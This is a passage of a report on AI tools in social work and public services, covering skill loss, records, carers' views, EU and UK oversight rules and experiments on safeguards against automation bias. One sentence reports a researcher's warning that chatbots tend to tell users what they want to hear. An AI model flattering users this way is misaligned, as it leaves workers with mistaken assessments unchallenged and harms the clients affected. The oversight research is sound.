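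Inquiries also tend to cover errors that somebody can see. Many Robodebt recipients knew roughly what they had earned, so they could tell the demand was wrong even if they couldn't prove it. But a Polish jobseeker assigned the wrong profile might never have learned about the training they missed.

Hindsight also makes these cases hard to judge. Once a woman has been killed, the low score and the officer's decision to accept it look obviously wrong, and details that seemed minor at the time look like warnings. A fairer test would have experienced officers rate her file alongside those of women who came to no harm, without knowing any of the outcomes.

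Inquiries are much better than override counts at explaining how a particular failure happened, because they can demand internal documents and question people under oath. The royal commission established that Taylor had raised her concerns months before the online system went live, which an override count would not have shown.

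## Evidence on professional skill and quality of care

An agency that relies on a person to catch a system's errors assumes that the person will stay able to catch them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, questioned this assumption for operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers had installed automatic controls because a machine could run the plant better than a person, then asked a person to watch the machine and take over if it failed. But an operator who only watches gets out of practice, and usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal.

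### How staff could lose skill

Part of the loss comes from lack of use. Bainbridge pointed out that people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. A benefits adviser who has spent a year asking a chatbot about medical deductions may forget that the rule depends on the client's age, and then not notice when the chatbot gives the rule for a younger client.

Staff may also get less feedback on their own judgement. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it was right. A hotline worker who reads the risk score before forming a view makes no separate judgement to compare with what happens later.

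Newcomers may never learn the task. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. An agency could therefore see no decline for years after introducing a tool, because the staff checking its output had learned the job without it.

Bainbridge also described how even a highly skilled person can lack an up-to-date picture of the situation. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A social worker with good judgement who approves AI drafts of the notes from six visits to a family may not remember that the explanation for a bruise changed between the second visit and the fifth, though they might have if they had written the notes themselves.

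*Ironies of Automation* argues from industrial examples and does not measure anyone's skill before and after automation. Caseworkers also keep more of their job than plant operators do, since they still interview people and visit homes. The paper's argument applies best to the tasks that a tool takes over.

### Writing an assessment as a way of thinking

Writing is the task where AI has spread fastest. Meers and colleagues cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text, including case notes, emails and reports. Gillian Ferguson and Maria Leedham (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence: implications for social work writing* that social workers use writing to work through their thinking as well as to record what they have seen.

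For example, a social worker starts to write that a father is "engaging well with services". She looks for evidence and finds that he has been polite on the phone but has missed two clinic appointments. She changes the sentence and rings the clinic. An AI draft of the same assessment might already contain the sentence, because the father sounded cooperative in the recorded meeting. She could still question it, but she could also accept it without looking for evidence.

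However, not all writing involves this kind of thought. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A social worker who copies a family's details into a fourth form probably learns nothing from it. Social workers need practice in deciding what the facts mean and which of them matter, so a tool that only records who said what should damage their skills less than one that also fills in the analysis section.

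A chatbot might improve a worker's thinking if the worker argues with it. In the CELCIS webinar *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026), Beth Weaver of the University of Strathclyde said that questions from colleagues help social workers think critically, and that a chatbot can provide a similar conversation. But she warned that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which would make them poor critics of a mistaken assessment.

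### The missing measurements in social work

No published study appears to test social workers' unaided judgement before and after they start using AI, or to follow students and newly qualified staff who trained with it. Weaver described the tools' influence on practitioners' critical thinking as "really understudied". Caroline Webb, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, said at the same webinar that the first social workers to have known only an AI-assisted profession are just now qualifying.

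The closest evidence from child protection comes from the Allegheny hotline. Staff hired after the risk score was introduced followed it slightly more closely than senior staff did, but handled wrong scores equally well. This is mildly reassuring about newcomers. However, they were still practising most of the job, because they took the calls and read the records themselves, and nobody tested how they performed without the score.

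Opinions about the risk are easier to find than evidence. A participant in Weaver's pilot study thought that a newer worker might use AI "as a bit more of a crutch". This is plausible, but it is one person's prediction about other people.

Agencies are unlikely to discover a loss of skill from their ordinary records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use reveal much more about how people apply existing skills than about whether they are learning new ones. For example, a council's system can count the assessments a new social worker completes with a drafting tool, but it can't show whether that person could have written a sound one alone.

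### Doctors who sometimes worked without the software

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

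The study covered 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

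The doctors had also become much busier. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without the software, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were hurrying, or because these patients had fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

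The examinations with the software switched on give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than before they had any software, even though randomised trials suggest that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Something such as the heavier workload or the change in patients may have reduced detection whether or not the software was on, although doctors becoming less attentive could have produced the same pattern.

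Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using the software made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. If so, they could still do the task but were making less effort, and the problem might disappear once they stopped expecting help.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

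| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

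The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and doctors at this stage of their careers would normally improve in that time, so unchanged performance could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have.

The two findings are compatible if the effect is temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, describes another study that followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. That study's team included developers of the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of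 deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Programmers learning something new

There is stronger evidence that people who use AI fail to acquire new skills than that they lose skills they already have. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

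The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person would need to supervise an AI programmer. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

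Programmers without the AI assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the unaided group how Trio worked. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with the assistant by how they used it.

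| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
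| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who used the assistant to understand the task scored about as well as those who had no assistant. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach. More able or curious programmers may have asked better questions, so the table does not show that telling everyone to ask about concepts would protect their learning.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to working life. It lasted about an hour and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so it did not test what people remembered a month later. The programmers would not need Trio in their jobs, and the researchers had told them to finish as fast as they could. They were new to Trio but not to programming, since more than half had coded for at least seven years.

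A much larger study also suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those listed for elite contests. For some elite programmers, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results in contests that prohibited AI. The study was not randomised, and contests that admit only skilled people tend to select those who used AI well.

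### What would have to be true of casework

The Polish result would apply to casework if a tool did the skilled part of the job and workers then had to do it without the tool. Workers still get most of the practice when a team sees a risk score after discussing a report. They get less when a transcription tool drafts the analysis, and they will sometimes have meetings they can't record. The Polish doctors' possible loss of focus would also have to occur in work that involves hours of conversation, not just in a visual search that takes minutes.

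The programmers more closely resemble a newly qualified social worker writing a first court report or an adviser learning the rules of a new benefit. The result would apply to these workers only if they learn from doing the work unaided. Programmers learn from mistakes because the program fails within seconds, but a social worker who writes a weak assessment may never find out. AI would therefore reduce learning more in offices where a supervisor reads and discusses first attempts than in offices where nobody does.

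The worry about heavy caseloads also depends on workers under pressure choosing the ways of using AI that teach them least. Having AI write all the code was the quickest approach in the experiment, which fits that worry. But people who asked the AI only about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer, and finished about as quickly as the average programmer without AI. If the same were true of benefits rules, an adviser could learn from a chatbot without taking much longer.

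### When clients gain although staff lose skill

A fall in workers' unaided skill does not necessarily mean worse service for clients, because the tool may improve faster than the workers decline. In a hypothetical example, a tool makes serious errors in 10 of every 100 assessments and workers catch 70% of them, leaving three. A later version makes four errors, but workers who are out of practice catch only 30%, leaving 2.8. Clients are slightly better off on average, but they are worse off when the tool is unavailable or when a case is so unusual that the tool does much worse than normal.

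Less experienced staff may gain most. In Norway, the software significantly increased detection only among the less experienced doctors. Shen and Tamkin cite similar results from call centres, consulting and legal work. Caseworkers with an accurate chatbot also answered far more benefits questions correctly than those without one. A family with a new adviser needs good advice now, and the skill that adviser gains over the next five years will do little to help them. But less experienced workers also have the most to learn, so an agency that gives them AI tools could improve their answers now while slowing their training.

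### Time and attention for clients

The strongest argument for drafting tools is that social workers already spend too little time with people. In the CELCIS webinar, Webb recalled the 2011 Munro review, which found that form-filling and performance targets were drawing workers in England away from direct work with children. A worker who spends most of the week at a keyboard also gets little practice at listening to frightened children, which is a professional skill too. Hoskins and van Ark (2025), in *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care*, argue that AI could reduce administration and improve care planning in a sector whose productivity has been falling for at least a decade.

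Some councils report large gains, though these are their own accounts of their trials. Meers and colleagues cite Sandwell Council's estimate that Magic Notes, a widely used transcription tool, cut administrative time by 63%. Solihull Council reported better conversations because social workers could concentrate on the person in front of them. Tarsem Singh Cooner, a professor of social work at the University of Birmingham, told the webinar that companies offer six-week trials that win workers over before anyone has measured the long-term effects.

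Practitioners who spend less time on notes do not necessarily spend more time with clients. According to Meers and colleagues, trials in healthcare found that AI note-taking significantly reduced the time practitioners spent on documentation but did not change the time they spent with patients. The patients may still have benefited, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at them. Workers can also misjudge how much time AI saves. Weaver described research in which police officers believed that AI helped them write reports faster when it did not, although the reports became more consistent and accurate.

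### Accuracy of the records

To find out whether AI makes case records better or worse, researchers would need to compare both AI-drafted notes and workers' own notes with recordings of the same meetings. The recordings matter because a tired worker writing up a visit two days later will forget things that a recording preserves.

Healthcare studies cited by Meers and colleagues had mixed findings. Nurses thought speech recognition made their documentation more accurate and consistent, while a trial of an AI note-taking tool found that it occasionally left information out. Webb added that the tools can help social workers with dyslexia or visual impairments, whose records might improve more than average.

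A record with more accurate facts may not be more useful. Weaver said that the standardised police reports lacked some of the nuance of reports officers wrote themselves. Similarly, a case file can list every appointment correctly but leave out why the previous social worker was worried.

### What carers and clients think

In an experiment with 1,102 English carers, Meers and colleagues tested whether people consider AI note-taking fair. About half of the carers looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment. Each read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful while a social worker carries out such an assessment. In one version, the social worker types notes on a laptop throughout. In the others, AI software summarises a recording, and the social worker either corrects the summary or uses it unchecked.

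Participants rated the process on nine aspects of fairness. The table shows four of them, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is best.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
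| respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

The checked AI summary scored about as well as typed notes on six of the nine aspects, but significantly lower on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information. The lower score for treating Alex as a person appears to conflict with the claim that AI makes meetings feel more human. However, the story did not say that the social worker paid Alex more attention when not typing, so participants had no reason to credit the software with that benefit.

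In written comments, some participants expected the software to retain details that a social worker would forget. Others would accept it if the person being assessed could refuse it, or read the summary and correct it. A third group disliked it but thought that overstretched services would adopt it anyway. The most critical participants said that software could not pick up a person's tone or distress.

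The experiment is good evidence that a human check matters to carers. It is weaker evidence of how clients feel in a real assessment, because participants were judging a short story and only 10% had been assessed themselves. They also knew whether the social worker had checked the summary, which a client usually can't see.

People who receive care have had a smaller part in the research. Weaver described a study in which Nesta, a British innovation charity, consulted 101 members of the public and 36 people receiving social care about Magic Notes. Participants saw that it could reduce paperwork but worried about errors if staff did not review its output. Cooner and Webb said there was almost no research on whether clients feel their social worker thinks about them more or less carefully when AI is involved.

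### Outcomes

The best evidence that a tool can improve clients' lives comes from the Colorado trial, in which children had fewer hospital admissions for injury when child-protection teams could see a risk score. There appears to be no comparable trial of AI transcription. Such a trial would need to follow clients long enough to see whether they received the right help, had to repeat their story to the next worker, or came back in crisis.

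Even the Colorado trial could not test Bainbridge's longest-term concern, that people who start out working with automation may never learn to do the work without it. The trial lasted less than a year and a half, and many of the workers had presumably learned to judge reports before the county introduced scores.

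## Tests of safeguards and rules on human oversight

Laws on AI in public services usually rely on a human reviewer to catch the system's errors. The main European and British rules differ in what they require of the reviewer and the employer, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that these systems are included because such decisions can significantly affect a person's livelihood and rights.

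The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the human oversight rule as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override that output. Suppliers must also help them stay aware that people may follow such output automatically or too readily, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

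The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties under the EU AI Act. An agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also tell clients when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The Act places few duties directly on the worker.

Making workers aware of automation bias is much easier than making them resistant to it. In the classic flight-simulator experiment, students knew that the computer aid could fail, but most still followed some of its wrong instructions. The EU AI Act requires more than awareness for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for a decision to stop someone's benefits.

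These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for benefits systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The same regulation weakened a training duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support their learning. This affects caseworkers because many of their tools may not count as high-risk. The European Commission's example of a system that is not high-risk is one that matches people with suitable support services and fills in part of their applications. A transcription tool that only writes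 up meetings probably falls outside the benefits category too. A child-protection risk score is harder to classify, since hotline workers use it to decide whether to investigate a family, not whether the family is entitled to benefits.

### Decisions that are human in name only

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. An agency might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision.

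In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit-rating company SCHUFA supplied a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

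It is less certain how the judgment applies to a public office that produces its own scores. But the court looked at how far the score determined the outcome, and an official's signature does not change that. On this reasoning, the Polish job centres, where staff reportedly changed fewer than one profile in 100, would have been in a weak legal position. A European office would be in a much stronger position if it used scores as Larimer County's teams did, because their decisions hardly followed the score. An agency whose staff nearly always agree with a system would need evidence that they had considered anything besides its output.

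Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

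In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says that a reviewer must weigh a recommendation against other information and not apply it as a matter of routine. The employer must give the reviewer the authority and competence to go against it. A benefits adviser who may change any recommendation, but has two minutes to read a 50-page file, would have little chance to use that authority.

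### England's guidance on AI in social care

On 20 November 2026, the UK Department for Education published national guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It is mainly for local authorities and comes with a short guide for practitioners. The guidance is non-statutory, so it adds no legal duties to those in data protection law.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes guidance on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children, said that the guidance keeps practitioners' judgement central and that "organisations must take responsibility" for governing and supporting the use of AI.

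Ontario's regulator of social workers tells them in its *Practice Notes* (OCSWSSW, 2026) that identifying and addressing the risks of their technology is their "sole responsibility". A social worker can correct wrong names and invented events in an AI-written draft, but only an employer, a supplier or an outside researcher is likely to have enough drafts to detect gender bias in the wording.

*Using AI in adult social care* (2026), from the Department of Health and Social Care, requires care homes and home-care companies in England to have a member of staff review any AI-written care plan for accuracy. It also warns that there is little evidence that AI can write truly personal plans. These are separate problems, because an accurate plan can still be so general that it would suit almost any resident.

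At a roundtable described in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, some people in the profession said that AI should play no role in decisions about someone's care. Taken literally, this stricter rule would prohibit using risk scores in those decisions, even if a person reviewed them carefully.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed officials' freedom to override the system, and others required meaningful human involvement. All of them assumed that people could judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, but Green concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot.

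His second point is that when an agency relies on the assumption anyway, the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a tool that would be unacceptable on its own. Suppose a benefits tool makes 100 serious errors a year and reviewers catch 30. The agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed every case. But workers will have signed off on the other 70 errors, which shifts some of the blame to them from the managers who bought the tool and the company that built it.

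The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Social Work Today reports from the British interviews about transcription tools that the duty to check often fell on frontline practitioners. This partly supports the comparison, but the interviews do not show whom employers or courts will blame for a serious error.

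### The reply, and Green's alternative

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also explain a decision, treat the client with dignity, slow down a process that moves too fast, or keep the service running when the software fails. An official who is poor at spotting faulty scores may still be good at listening to claimants. The professors want lawmakers to decide which of these jobs the person has and design the role to suit it.

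This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not justify a policy that relies on them to catch errors. The Allegheny hotline records bear more directly on Green's argument. Workers there often made sensible decisions when the software displayed a wrong score, which is evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But they also had about half an hour per report and access to the correct records. Whether reviewers can catch errors seems to depend on conditions like these, so an agency has to find out for its own tool and office.

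Green proposes moving from human oversight to "institutional oversight", in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it before the agency adopted the tool. Under such a rule, Robodebt's designers would have had to defend their use of averaged income publicly. Compliance officers checking individual debts had no power to make them do so.

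The proposal has drawbacks. A small council cannot easily run a trial, and in child protection nobody may know which decisions were right. Delay can also harm clients if the tool would have helped them, as the score in Larimer County probably did. Sharing the work would make trials easier for small councils. When 85 English and Scottish councils use the same transcription tool, one good test of how well social workers catch its errors could serve them all.

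### Who has taken part in the tests

Many experiments have tested safeguards, but few involved the kind of staff that public agencies employ. The online volunteers in other experiments have no clients, no colleagues to ask and little to lose from a mistake.

| Safeguard | Public-service staff | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Used in Douglas County, but without a randomised comparison | Veterinary radiologists, online volunteers |
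| Prompts that force reflection | – | Online volunteers |
| Explanations | Dutch police officers | Online volunteers |
| Links to sources | – | Law students standing in for court staff, online volunteers |
| Confidence scores | – | Online volunteers |
| Warnings and practice with failures | – | Students |
| Accountability | – | Students, airline pilots |
| Planted errors | – | Volunteers searching images of luggage |
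| Protected time | – | Online volunteers |

A dash means that no published experiment with such staff appears to exist.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Workers who write down their own judgement before seeing the system's answer can compare the two, and they keep practising the skill. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order of work in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used AI to help look for signs of disease in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer first.

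Those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer to complete the task.

An agency that adopts this order should expect to lose some good advice along with the bad. The radiologists' reluctance to consult a colleague is especially worrying in child protection, where a disagreement between worker and score is often a good reason to talk to someone. Douglas County had its teams discuss each report before they saw the score, and the recordings show that they also tended to explain away scores that conflicted with their view.

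### Prompts that force reflection

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran the best-known early test of "cognitive forcing", which means making people stop and think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online volunteers chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

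These volunteers still accepted some wrong suggestions, but fewer than people who saw the advice with only an explanation or a measure of certainty. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. A tired caseworker who dislikes the extra step might find a way to avoid it, much as Allegheny workers came to treat written explanations as a chore.

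A newer test, *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that making people respond to an argument is not enough. Online volunteers predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. A simple model gave recommendations that were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then commented on each fact in the case. One group had to say whether they agreed with some of the comments, one at a time. Another group saw all the comments at once, and a third saw none.

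Neither way of presenting the comments significantly improved accuracy. The researchers told GPT-4 to explain how each fact could support the model's recommendation, so the volunteers considered only one side of the case. For example, GPT-4 treated someone's ten years of education as a reason to predict a low income. A prompt that asked what the recommendation left out might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

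Li and colleagues then trained software to choose which comments to show, based on how earlier volunteers had reacted to them. Showing this smaller selection did raise accuracy and reduce overreliance. The method needs many past cases with known answers and a record of how people reacted to the comments. A benefits agency could collect these for questions about rules, but a child-protection office would struggle to.

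### When more scepticism means more mistakes

The radiologists show why a fall in overreliance can be a misleading measure of success. People who simply accept less advice will follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

Suppose a caseworker adopts the chatbot's answer on a share **f** of questions and works unaided on the rest. If **a** is the chatbot's accuracy and **u** is the caseworker's own, then:

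**overall accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × u**

Accepting fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong, therefore helps only if the caseworker is more accurate than the chatbot. The table applies this to the 35 food-assistance questions from the experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, who got 38% right unaided and adopted roughly 54% of the suggestions. The table assumes that the chatbot is right 85% of the time, and its two safeguards are hypothetical.

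| | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 71% | 17% | 63% |
| Caseworkers adopt only 40% of all suggestions | 63% | 23% | 57% |
| Caseworkers adopt 40% of wrong suggestions and 54% of correct ones | 71% | 23% | 64% |

Both safeguards reduce overreliance by the same amount. The first makes the service worse because it increases underreliance, which already kept caseworkers' scores from rising with the best chatbots. The second helps a little, but it requires people to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which these caseworkers could hardly do.

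If the chatbot were right only 60% of the time on the easy questions, blanket caution would make sense there, because caseworkers were right 75% of the time unaided. It can also make sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. An agency that would rather make ten needless phone calls than miss one injury could accept lower average accuracy to miss fewer injuries. It should report both kinds of error so that others can see the tradeoff.

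### Explanations and links to sources

Explanations often make AI advice more persuasive, although they are meant to help people judge each suggestion separately. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that online volunteers accepted more of an AI's recommendations when explanations came with them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A short explanation made no difference to Dutch police officers' trust in a recommended location.

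In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 online volunteers solve mazes with help from an AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer much quicker to check. They made little difference on easy mazes.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources among 308 online volunteers who answered questions with a chatbot. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links made them rely less on incorrect ones. In casework, an explanation such as "the client qualifies because the expense is medical" saves no checking time, since the adviser still has to find the rule. A link to the paragraph that limits the deduction to elderly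 and disabled clients saves the adviser that search.

The best evidence from work like casework is the court-file experiment. Law students caught most of the errors made by an AI assistant that quoted its sources, though the quotations may not have been the reason. Among the safeguards that change what the screen shows, links to sources look the most promising for questions about rules, because they make checking easier rather than making people generally suspicious.

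A reader may take the presence of a source link as proof and never open it. Links also lead only to what the system found, not to a more recent rule or a case note that it missed.

### Confidence scores and warnings

Confidence scores can help workers focus their limited time on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. If six of the errors are among those 20, an adviser who spends 15 minutes checking each marked answer could find six errors in five hours. Checking all 100 answers would take 25 hours and could find all ten.

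Confidence scores help only if they are accurate, so that answers marked "90% sure" are right about nine times in ten. Even then, people may not know how to use them. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Online volunteers followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but their decisions became no more accurate overall. The researchers point out that when the AI's confidence is low, people can improve on its answer only if they have knowledge it lacks.

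Expressing uncertainty in plain language may work better than giving a percentage. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 online volunteers answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, although they still accepted some wrong ones. However, workers may treat an answer without such a phrase as safe, which makes omission errors more likely.

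A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so at best it makes people a little more sceptical of all of them. Experiencing a failure seems to affect people more than reading about one. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained students to manage a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but their checks were still incomplete.

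This suggests giving a new benefits adviser an afternoon of practice cases in which the chatbot is sometimes wrong in realistic ways. The practice should also include cases where ignoring the chatbot is a mistake, because a few dramatic failures could lead the adviser to distrust a tool that is usually right.

### Accountability for reasons

People who expect to justify a decision should examine the evidence more carefully before making it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a flight-simulation experiment with students. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. An earlier experiment with professional pilots found no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for mistakes.

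Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describe a version of their Dutch experiment on stereotypes in which some participants, chosen at random, learn before deciding that they will be held accountable. The timing matters because a worker who learns only afterwards that reasons are needed can invent them to fit the decision.

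Accountability rules can easily favour accepting an AI recommendation, as they did in Allegheny, where staff needed a supervisor's approval and written reasons only when they overrode a high score. An agency could instead ask staff to explain a random sample of all their decisions. Accepting a recommendation would then be as likely to require an explanation as overriding one.

The main drawback of requiring written reasons is that it adds more writing to jobs that already have too much of it. A newer problem is that a worker can ask a chatbot to produce the reasons. A ten-minute conversation with a supervisor about one randomly chosen case would be harder to fake, and the worker might learn something from it.

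### Planted errors

Airport security already uses planted errors. Software adds images of weapons to some X-rays of real luggage, then immediately tells screeners whether they caught the false threat. This is done because people miss more targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) showed with volunteers in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. After short bursts of practice with many weapons and immediate feedback, volunteers missed fewer weapons when they became rare again.

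Workers who check good AI drafts face the same difficulty, because most drafts contain no serious errors. Planting errors in some drafts would keep workers alert and let the agency measure what share of errors they catch, which it can't learn from override counts. If social workers caught 28 of 40 planted errors, the agency would have an imprecise but useful estimate of 70%, with an uncertainty range of about 55% to 82%. To detect underreliance, the agency should also count how often workers change correct sentences in a comparable set of drafts with no planted errors.

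Results from luggage screening may not carry over to case notes, because reading a note is different from scanning an image. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Leaving a grandmother's worry about an unlocked medicine cabinet out of a note would be a fair test, but giving a child's age as 94 would test little.

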